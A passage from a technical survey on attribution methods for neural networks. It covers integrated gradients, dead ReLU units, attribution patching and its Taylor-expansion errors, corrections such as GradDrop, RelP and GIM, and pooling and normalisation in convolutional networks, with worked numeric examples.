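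Gradients violate an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which requires a feature to get non-zero credit if an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Including the biases doesn't fix this. Srinivas and Fleuret's exact split gives the whole output to the constant 1 at the front of the formula, so the credits sum to the output but x still gets none.

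A residual connection doesn't fix the zero gradient either. The same function can be written as a residual block, x − ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2 the block's only unit is active, but the slope is 1 along the residual connection and −1 through the block, so the total is still 0. Two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradient, however they are built, but their direct contributions can differ. In the residual version, the input contributes 2 and the block contributes −1.

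### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is integrated gradients. For a baseline x′ and an input x, the credit to feature i is its change times its average slope on the line between them:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is exactly the change in the output. In practice, a program adds up gradients at a finite number of points, usually 20 to 300 according to the paper.

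In the running example with its original threshold, the slope is 2 until x₀ reaches ½, then 6 until 5/6, then 3. From a baseline of 0 the credit to the input is therefore

2 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅙ = 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5

As with DeepLIFT, no bias terms are left over.

The result depends on that baseline. For the function above at x = 2, a baseline of −1 gives x a credit of 2, a baseline of 0 gives 1, and a baseline of 1.5 gives 0, because the output is already 1 at x = 1.5. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices as all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, and baselines designed for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. They want studies to report which baseline they used. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's score on the baseline is near zero.

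Integrated gradients can also return zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with the input (0, 0) and the baseline (−1, −1). Along the line between them, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2, so every gradient is zero and both features get zero attribution. Yet the output at (2.1, 0) is 0.1, so the features can matter.

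They present this as a failure of the method, which seems too harsh, because the output is 0 at both ends of the line and there is no difference to explain. From a baseline of (3, 3), where the output is 4, the method gives each feature −2 for helping to switch the unit off. Their own method adds a term for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, but a ReLU that is off also has zero curvature. For softplus, one of the smooth functions they mention, the curvature equals the slope times one minus the slope, so it is never larger than the slope and approaches zero when the slope does.

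A more troubling case, which Sundararajan and colleagues mention for another purpose, is min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients assign all of the increase to x₁. The function can be written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so x₂ acts only through the ReLU, which is off along the whole line from the baseline to the input. But setting x₂ to 0 switches the ReLU on and lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value assigns ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, but anyone who wants to know whether x₂ was needed has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

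*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines conductance, the part of the integrated gradient that flows through a given unit inside the network. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the unit by the change in the unit at each point on the line, and adds up the products. In the running example, block 1 adds nothing until x₀ = ½. Its output then grows by ⅔ while block 2 is off and the slope is 2, and by another ⅓ while block 2 is on and the slope is 1. Its conductance is 2 × ⅔ + 1 × ⅓ = 5/3, or about 1.67, between the total effect of 1.5 and the direct contribution of 2.

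Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier by switching off filters one at a time. On 100 ImageNet images, the fall in the top class's score correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They warn that single removals favour gradient times activation. The test also covered only the ten filters ranked highest by each measure, so it could not reveal important filters that gradient times activation had scored at zero. They also trained small classifiers on the filters selected using each measure. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation, but with twenty the gap was about three points.

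### Why units die

Some units are dead before training starts. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, consider plain ReLU networks whose random weights are as likely to be positive as negative. On a given input, each unit is then off with probability ½, and all n units of a layer are off with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The input therefore keeps at least one unit on in each of k layers with probability

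(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ

The probability that no layer is dead at initialization is about 4% for 50 layers of four units and above 99.9% for 50 layers of 16 units. The death of whole layers at initialization is therefore a problem for deep, narrow networks. It is negligible in current language models because their layers are wide, although individual units can still die.

Most of the dead units that researchers have counted died during training. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues followed the 3,904 filters of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The number of dead filters rose sharply early in training, and few recovered. High learning rates increased the number of dead filters, as did stronger regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero.

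Their explanation is that an active unit's weights move partly at random, because each training step uses a different sample of the data. If the weights drift into a region where the unit is always off, the gradient vanishes and the random movement stops, so the unit stays off unless its inputs change. To test this, they trained small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with pure noise in place of the usual updates. Noise taken from real gradients, which is zero for dead units, left about as many units dead as ordinary training did, while Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of dead units, left far fewer.

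Units may not go unused only by accident. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 units in each feedforward block. They counted a unit as unused if it was zero on all 8,192 tokens of a batch. In the first layer, 97% of units were in use at the start and 13% at the end. In the last layer, use rose from 87.5% to 95.6%, so some initially unused units came into use. Few units switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was at its highest, but many did soon after. Wild and Anderson interpret this timing as a sign that the model settles on certain features during training and stops using unnecessary units.

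Their own figures suggest that the learning rate may have some effect. At a third of the standard peak rate, the first layer ended with 37% of its units in use instead of 13%. But a rate higher than the standard one gave 20%, so the share of units in use does not consistently fall as the rate rises.

Wild and Anderson also tested whether the unused units mattered. At step 50,000 of a million, they took every unit that was unused in one batch, about 30% of the total, and forced it to stay at zero from then on. Accuracy did not differ measurably from ordinary training, whereas masking the same number of random units ruined the model. This supports giving such units zero credit. The model may still have needed them at some point, because when Wild and Anderson trained a new model with only as many units per layer as an earlier one had ended up using, it performed substantially worse, and a similar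 fraction of its units again fell out of use.

### Counts in language models

The best-known count of dead units comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* by Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023). They ran the OPT models, a family of ReLU transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units never activated. Nearly all the dead units were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. They add that some of these units may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. This is a bigger concern for the smaller samples, since a unit that activates on one token in 100,000 would look dead in most batches of 8,192 tokens.

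Later counts include models with gated blocks. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained such models with ReLU gates and 1.5 billion parameters, some with a mild penalty on activations. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, measured current models that use squared ReLU, including the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, but gives no count of dead units.

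| Study | Model | Inactive on an average token | Never active in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | OPT-66B | – | over 70% in some early layers |
| Wild and Anderson | Six-layer ReLU transformer | 93–97%, by layer | 4–87%, by layer |
| Cetin and colleagues | Gated ReLU, no penalty | 84% | – |
| Cetin and colleagues | Gated ReLU, mild penalty | 99.5% | over 30% |
| *BitSparse* | Nemotron-H, squared ReLU | 93% | – |

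The two columns on the right measure different things. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, 97% of units are off on an average token, but only 4% are off throughout a batch. Gradient attribution on one input therefore leaves out most of the units in the block. Many of these units would switch on for a different input, so swapping in values from another prompt may activate them.

The dead units in the model with the mild penalty seem to have done little harm. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, against 46.4% without the penalty. Cetin and colleagues also tried nudging the gate weights of dead units back towards random starting values after every training step. This almost eliminated dead units and gave an accuracy of 46.6%, but the differences between these three accuracies are probably noise.

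### Smooth and gated units

Most recent language models use smooth activation functions, which have no exactly flat region. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing the ReLU with a SiLU (another name for Swish) raised the average number of non-zero units per layer from 911 to all 5,632. *Sparsing Law* (2024) reports that training on more data made ReLU models sparser and SiLU models less sparse.

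Gradients through GELU and SiLU units rarely vanish completely, but they can be small or have an unexpected sign. At z = −3, where a ReLU has zero slope, a GELU has a slope of about −0.01 and a SiLU about −0.09, so the SiLU passes back about 9% of the gradient with its sign reversed. A GELU also has zero slope at the bottom of its dip, near z = −0.75, where its output is −0.17. A unit can therefore block the gradient without being inactive or on a flat stretch of the curve.

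Researchers looking for dead units in smooth networks must choose a threshold. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues counted filters whose output stayed below 0.01 in magnitude, and found that these filters accumulated during training with Swish and with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope below zero.

A gated unit can die even if its activation function has no flat region. The unit outputs SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are linear functions of the input, and an outgoing weight multiplies the result. If u is zero, the unit is inactive and passes no gradient to g, but u still receives gradient as long as the gate is open. If all the unit's weights shrink to a fraction t of their size, its contribution shrinks like t³, because SiLU(g) is about g/2 for small g. *Dead Directions* (2026) derives this rate for this kind of block. The gradient for each of the three sets of weights contains the other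 two as factors, so the gradients that could restore the unit shrink like t². At t = 0.1, the contribution is a thousandth of its original size and the gradients are a hundredth of theirs.

The optimiser can make this worse. Muon, which many developers of large language models use, rescales the update to a whole weight matrix so that all its main directions have equal strength. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) show in *Aurora* that in the tall matrices that feed a gated block, some rows can still get much smaller updates than others. Each row belongs to one unit, so a unit with small updates stays weak and keeps getting small updates. They count a unit as dead if both its gradient and its updates stay low throughout training, which is different from outputting zero. By that test, they found dead units in their own models. They also found strong evidence of them in published models trained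 with Muon, mainly in early layers. Giving every row an update of equal size largely prevented the problem.

### Do residual connections reduce the harm?

Residual connections don't prevent units from dying. ResNet-18 and all the language models in the table have them. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) found that ReLUs died more often and faster in deeper networks, even residual ones with batch normalisation. Some evidence suggests that residual connections help partially. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) reports that activations in image classifiers were sparsest in layers without skip connections, though those layers may also differ from the others in other ways.

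Residual connections limit the damage from dead units. In a plain network, a single layer of dead units anywhere removes the gradient for every parameter except the last biases. Rister and Rubin include residual connections among the features that mitigate the death of networks, because, as in the two-block example, the signal and the gradient both still get past the dead block. Even so, *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Residual Learning* (2024) derives bounds on depth suggesting that very deep residual networks can still lose all information about the input.

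Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, make a stronger claim about training. A singularity, in their sense, is a setting of the weights at which some weights stop affecting the output separately, so that the error is flat in some direction. They describe three kinds:

- In an elimination singularity, a unit always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights have no effect.
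- In an overlap singularity, two units have the same incoming weights, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.
- In a linear dependence singularity, one unit's output is a fixed combination of the outputs of others.

Skip connections break all three by taking a different value for each unit from the previous layer and adding it to that unit. Even if a unit's incoming weights are all zero, the added value makes its total nonzero on some inputs, so its outgoing weights matter again.

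Orhan and Pitkow trained fully connected ReLU networks on small photographs. With 20 layers, plain networks had the largest share of nearly flat directions during training and learned most slowly. Networks with extra skip connections from every earlier layer had the smallest share and learned fastest. To separate the effect of flat directions from that of vanishing gradients, they also trained plain networks with a penalty that pulled each bias towards its own random target, which makes units differ and can keep more of them active. Gradients vanished early in training, as in ordinary plain networks, but accuracy improved, though not to the level of the residual networks. They say that singularities are only part of the explanation. *Beyond Skip Connection* (2024), which studied very deep convolutional networks, also found skip connections to be the most important part of its remedy for elimination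 singularities.

The claim is narrower than it sounds because a "unit" in these networks is one entry of a layer's whole output, ReLU(Wx + b) + x. If the ReLU is off on every input, the skip connection keeps that entry non-zero, but the weights into the ReLU get no gradient because their gradient has the ReLU's slope, which is zero, as a factor. In a transformer's feedforward block, the hidden units lie between two weight matrices and have no skip connections of their own. Their outgoing weights are exposed to elimination singularities just as in a plain network, which is consistent with the large numbers of dead units in OPT.

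## First-order estimates of what a component does, and their errors

Activation patching measures a component's total effect directly, but it requires rerunning the network once for every component. *AtP* counts 2.7 billion units to patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, because it counts each unit separately at each position. Attribution patching replaces all these reruns with one gradient.

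### One gradient for every component

Let a be a component's value on the prompt under study, a′ its value on a reference prompt, and M the number to explain, such as the gap between two logits. Activation patching reruns the model with a′ in place of a and reports

Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

Attribution patching estimates this difference with the first term of a Taylor expansion:

Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every slope. The rest is multiplication, so adding components barely increases the computation. Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching* that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much computation as the estimate. If a′ is zero, the estimate is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. For block 1 of the running example,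 the estimate is −1, while the true effect is −1.5.

Like gradient times activation, the estimates can be summed within a layer but, as Nanda notes, not across layers, because an early head's estimate already includes its effects through later heads.

A finer version, edge attribution patching, scores the connection between two components. It multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the slope of M with respect to the later component's input. Researchers use it to search for circuits, the small sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour.

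### Small patches and large ones

Nanda expected the estimate to work when the patch changes a small part of the residual stream, and tested this on GPT-2 Small with a task in which the model has to pick the name that occurs only once. Gong and colleagues used the same task. The estimates matched activation patching well for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first feedforward block.

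Normalisation explains part of the difference, since it makes the slope along a vector's own direction zero. A patch that replaces the whole stream can lie largely along that direction, and its estimated effect is then close to zero. A single head's output is usually nearly perpendicular to the stream, as most pairs of directions are in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For a small change in such a direction, normalisation acts like division by a constant. Nanda suggests freezing the normalisation scale when the patch is large.

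Large patches are also more likely to contain several features that only work together. The heads that copy the right name depend on both which name occurs twice and where each name appears. A gradient measures the effect of changing each while the other stays fixed, so it misses any effect that requires both to change. A large patch can also move an attention weight from near 0 to near 1, and the slope is close to zero at both ends.

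The first feedforward block of GPT-2 Small is a special case because it seems to work as an extension of the token embedding, which covers only about 50,000 tokens. A straight line between the vectors of two tokens passes through points that the later layers do not normally receive, so there is little reason to expect a linear approximation to hold along it.

Nanda recommends the method for finding candidate components, which activation patching can then check. Missing a component is therefore worse than a false alarm, because activation patching will reveal a false alarm but won't be run on components that the method ranked too low.

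### Saturation and cancellation

In 2024, *AtP* investigated these missed components in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found that many were missed because attention was saturated or effects cancelled out.

An attention head computes its softmax scores by taking the dot product of a query vector, from the position that receives information, with key vectors from the positions that supply it. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. Suppose a patch lowers that score, measured relative to the other positions, from 6 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02, about 45 times too small.

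The query-key correction computes this step exactly and leaves the linear approximation for what follows. For queries it works like this:

1. Run the reference prompt and store its queries.
2. Run the original prompt and store its keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the new queries with the old keys to get the attention weights that each patched query would produce.
4. Subtract the old weights, and multiply the difference by the slope of M with respect to the weights.

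The same method applies to keys, with the roles of queries and keys reversed. In the example, the estimate now includes the full fall of 0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less extra compute than two forward passes.

Cancellation needs a different remedy. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

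The remedy is GradDrop, which runs a separate backward pass for each layer:

1. Choose a layer and set to zero the gradient that flows back through what this layer adds to the residual stream.
2. Estimate the effects of all components with the altered gradient.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Add up the absolute values of a component's estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one, because dropping the component's own layer always gives it zero.

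In a 12-layer model where a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect, the estimate for the component above is 1 when GradDrop drops that later layer, 0 when it drops the component's own layer, and 0.01 when it drops any of the other ten. The GradDrop score is therefore 1.1/11 = 0.1, which happens to equal the true effect. In general, the score only needs to be large enough for the component to make the shortlist. Because GradDrop takes absolute values, its scores can rank components, but their sum is no longer meaningful.

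*AtP* supports the cancellation explanation with the ratio of direct to total effect, which is high when an indirect effect offsets the direct one. Of three units that GradDrop raised from very low ranks, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for units that have any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. They recommend using both GradDrop and the query-key correction for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the query-key correction for attention and the plain gradient for feedforward units.

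These experiments tested how well the methods rank components. They give no evidence about how close the estimated sizes are to the true ones.

### The error as a Taylor remainder

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the sizes in five families of language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. With δ for the change a′ − a, they write the error of the estimate as

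Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's values. It describes how the slopes change as the component changes. For example, if the component is a single number a and M = a³, changing a from 1 to 2 raises M by 7. The gradient term accounts for 3 of this increase, the quadratic term for another 3, and the remainder for 1.

Computing the Hessian of a large component would take a lot of computation, but the formula uses only the Hessian's product with δ. A second backward pass through the first one gives this product. The corrected estimate took just under three times as long as the plain one.

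If the patch is large, a curve fitted at one end can be far off at the other. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. For smooth functions, their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². In the running example, the quadratic term doesn't help, because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its kink. Using five steps still improves the estimate from −1 to −1.4, close to the true effect of −1.5, because the last two steps start below block 2's threshold.

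To score the methods, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
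| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On the name task, the correction works very well in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for the quadratic approximation. With five steps, the error is only modestly lower than the plain gradient's.

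The factual results fit less well with the idea that the quadratic term dominates the error, because correcting for that term removes only about a sixth of the error in Gemma-2-2B. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values, as integrated gradients do, leaves an error of 40.57%. With enough points this average must converge on the exact effect, but in Pythia-410M the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. Either the effect changes too abruptly for 35 points to capture, or part of the measured error has another source. The factual prompts were also a harsher test than the name task, because the researchers replaced one token with a random one instead of just swapping names.

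### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and not from the non-linearity of the patched component. For a feedforward unit that turns z into f(z), they compared the unit's own curvature, f″(z), with the curvature of the final output with respect to z. The second was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. A correction that used f″(z) alone left errors above 750%. In their view, this explains why earlier repairs, which look only at the patched component, are incomplete. (That describes the query-key correction better than GradDrop, which alters the gradient in later layers.)

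For attention heads the conclusion has to be right. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map, so any curvature must arise later. For feedforward units, the evidence seems to me weaker than the numbers suggest. By the chain rule, the curvature of the output with respect to z is

g f″(z) + h f′(z)²

where g and h are the slope and curvature of the output with respect to f(z). A proper local correction would use g f″(z). The formula that Zhang and Wang tested leaves out g, which differs from unit to unit, so a low correlation could appear even if the unit's own non-linearity caused most of the error.

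Another result suggests that the error in a gradient estimate often comes from the unit's own activation function. Patching a unit before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it afterwards, because the later layers receive the same value either way, so only the gradient estimate differs. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. The later layers are identical in the two cases, so the difference must come from the unit itself. *AtP* had already patched units after the activation function, because this makes the output more nearly linear in the patched value.

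### Typical components and important ones

Many practitioners find that gradient scores are almost identical to the effects of removing components one at a time, especially with integrated gradients. They cite this as a reason to prefer edge attribution patching to slower searches, though some worry about saturated softmaxes.

First-order estimates are close to the measured effects for typical components. The median error for attention heads was 4 to 7% in the four models for which Zhang and Wang report it, and the quadratic correction reduced it to about 1%. For the whole residual stream, the median first-order error was 42% in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia-410M, as expected from Nanda's argument about large patches.

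However, the median is a poor guide to the components that matter most, because most heads have little effect on any given task, and a method can estimate near-zero effects accurately but large ones badly. The errors of 18 to 61% in the table above are for the five strongest components. Over all heads, Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and true effects, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 across the tasks. The quadratic correction barely changed this correlation. The correction helped mostly near the cut-off, where a small change in score decides whether a head is included in the circuit.

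The gradient estimate understates the effect of L4H11, a head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated tokens. The head's true effect on the name task is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but the estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 estimates would miss it. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang flag estimates that may be wrong, without needing to know the true effect, by dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the gradient estimate. For L4H11 this ratio is 1.32, so the correction is larger than the estimate it corrects. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such an error. These false alarms do little harm, since the next step is just to compute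 the correction. On the GPT-2 name task, correcting only the heads flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation.

### Correction from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) takes a more statistical approach. The method uses activation patching to measure the errors in the estimates for a few components, then uses these errors to help correct the estimates for the rest. It relies on two regularities. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Over many prompts of one task, the estimate for a given component tends to be wrong in the same direction.

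For a single prompt, the method sorts a layer's components by estimate size and divides them into eight equal groups. It measures a small sample from every group exactly and adds the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates. If most sampled effects are about 0.02 higher than estimated, every unmeasured estimate rises by 0.02. The method uses the rest of the measurement budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly.

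The natural alternative is to use all the exact measurements to check the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 feedforward units per layer, the researchers made 256 exact measurements per layer. With equal computing time, the method's average error was 17% lower than the alternative's on the name task, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14 to 18% lower.

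The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest components instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. The correction also helps mainly with small effects. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten strongest units in Gemma, so it adds little for someone who only wants a shortlist.

For analyses of many prompts, the method measures each head's average error on a calibration set and adds it to the head's average estimate on new prompts, without measuring those prompts exactly. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because calibration had favoured heads on prompts where their estimates were large. Where the correction helps, it is projected to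 save more computation than calibration used after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, they recommend checking the largest estimates directly.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) implements this mostly by freezing attention weights, normalisation scales and the factor Φ(z) in a GELU. Where a gate multiplies another function of the input, it halves the gradient to avoid giving both factors full credit. The method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

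Attribution patching and RelP were both compared with activation patching on 100 pairs of name-task prompts in eight models. For the outputs of feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved on attribution patching most for feedforward blocks and the residual stream, the large components for which Nanda had expected gradients to fail.

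Coefficients that are wrong for tiny changes can predict the effect of patching better than the true slopes, because patching makes large changes. For example, a GELU outputs −0.159 at z = −1, and a patch that raises z to 0 raises the output to 0. The tangent at z = −1 has a slope of −0.083, so it predicts a fall of 0.083. The frozen factor is 0.159, so it predicts the actual rise of 0.159. The match is exact only when the patch moves z to 0.

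Freezing attention weights also has a drawback, since it gives no credit to a component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends. Edin, Christensen and colleagues consider this loss potentially crucial, and their method, GIM, keeps a gradient through the softmax.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid the problem in another way, without a reference prompt. Their method starts from the target token's readout vector and carries it back through the network. At each block, it adds what the block would pass on to that token's logit, given the activations stored in the forward pass. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the propagated vector at its depth. In a gated unit, half the credit goes through the gate and half through the value it multiplies. In an attention head, half goes through the value vectors and a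 quarter each through the queries and keys.

On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for all 1,024 heads correlated at 0.80 with activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads with real effects but only 0.39 over all heads, most of which do almost nothing. Jantsch and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall where components interact strongly, because the method discards second-order terms. The half-and-half weights are a compromise, because component scores were best with about 80% of the credit going through gates, queries and keys, and input-token scores were best with 30 to 50%.

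In tests of component rankings, which zero out components or restore them in order of importance, the method's combined score on factual prompts was 123.5, against 81.4 for attribution patching. On the name task, the method scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but ranking heads by activation size alone scored 92.9. That result suggests the test is not very good at comparing attribution methods.

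### Single effects and whole circuits

The methods so far try to predict what happens when one component changes. A circuit has to meet another standard, faithfulness, which means that the behaviour should persist when the selected connections keep their values and everything else takes its value from a reference prompt. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) designed GIM to find circuits that meet this standard, in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

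The main example is an attention head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two positions moves that position's weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The two scores therefore jointly determine the output, even though removing either one alone has no effect.

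The gradient reflects the single removals. The slope of the output with respect to score j is

s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

where s_j is the attention weight and g_j is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. For the first position this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Edin and colleagues prove that the slope is always small when all positions with sizeable weights contribute about equally.

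GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. If they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the slope for the first score is 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08 instead of 0.
- It freezes the normalisation scale, so that a component's credit doesn't shrink because the scale would adjust after its removal.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two functions of the same input, including queries and keys, because slope times input would otherwise count the product twice.

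With these changes, GIM achieved the best results of its time on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test of faithfulness. But Zhang and Wang found that it estimated single effects significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when they scored the five strongest components. On the GPT-2 name task, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M that scored the typical head instead, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

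These results are compatible because the two tests require opposite treatment of redundant components. In the attention example, the correct effect of either score alone is 0, so GIM's 0.08 is an error. But a circuit chosen by single effects would leave out both scores and fail to reproduce the behaviour. Crediting both scores gives a faithful circuit but inaccurate single effects. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that the accurate single-component effects from their own correction don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

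In practice, more accurate estimates of single effects often still produce better circuits. Zhang and Wang applied their five-step correction to single connections in six combinations of model and task from the benchmark. In five, the resulting circuits beat those from edge attribution patching on both of the benchmark's measures, and they also beat those from EAP-IG. EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts, so it doesn't rely on a single point, where the output may be locally flat (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance of the established methods on the benchmark, although gradient-based scores vary a lot between inputs.

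The exception was the name task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 on the measure of recovered performance (higher is better) and the five-step correction scored 2.15. EAP-IG may have done better because it moves all components from one prompt towards the other at once, so its scores include interactions that patches of single connections leave out.

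## Whether the assumptions hold in convolutional networks

Gradient estimates work in any differentiable network, but direct contributions are exact only if the residual connections carry the stream to each addition unchanged and nothing non-linear follows the addition. Some convolutional networks have no residual connections. The original ResNet has them but applies a ReLU after every addition. A later redesign of ResNet comes close to meeting both conditions.

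### Plain networks and pooling

VGG-16 and VGG-19 are chains of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling layers, with fully connected layers at the end. Only the last hidden layer contributes directly to the output, so splitting the output exactly over anything earlier requires a locally linear map.

Max pooling replaces each small square of neighbouring values with the largest of them, and it does not preserve sums. Suppose component A contributes 3 and 1 to two neighbouring positions, and component B contributes 0 and 4. The totals are 3 and 5, so the layer outputs 5. Pooling each component separately would give 3 and 4, which sum to 7. Freezing the choice of position restores additivity. The second position has the larger total, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. But A then gets no credit for the 3 it contributed to the first position, which would become the output if B were removed.

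Average pooling uses fixed weights, so it preserves sums. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) treats both average pooling and max pooling as convolutions, with a constant filter for average pooling and a mask that depends on the input for max pooling.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation still matches gradient times input when a ReLU network also contains max pooling. The credits this rule assigns can jump when a ReLU switches or when max pooling selects a different position. In VGG-16, the basic rule, which follows the network's own gradients, was the least stable of the rules they tested. A perturbation with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁵ changed its map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06 to 0.11% for the other rules.

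### What else lies on the path in a ResNet

At test time, batch normalisation multiplies its input by a fixed scale and adds a fixed offset. With a stored mean of 2, a standard deviation of 4, a learned scale of 2 and a shift of 3, it turns x into 0.5x + 2. If x is the sum of 4 and −2, the two parts become 2 and −1, and the added constant of 2 belongs to neither.

In the original ResNet, the last normalisation in each block comes just before the addition, so this constant is part of the block's output. It matters only when an analyst splits the block further or traces credit back to the pixels. Some versions of relevance propagation skip normalisation layers. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead merges each normalisation layer with a neighbouring layer, and reports that this works better than skipping them in convolutional networks.

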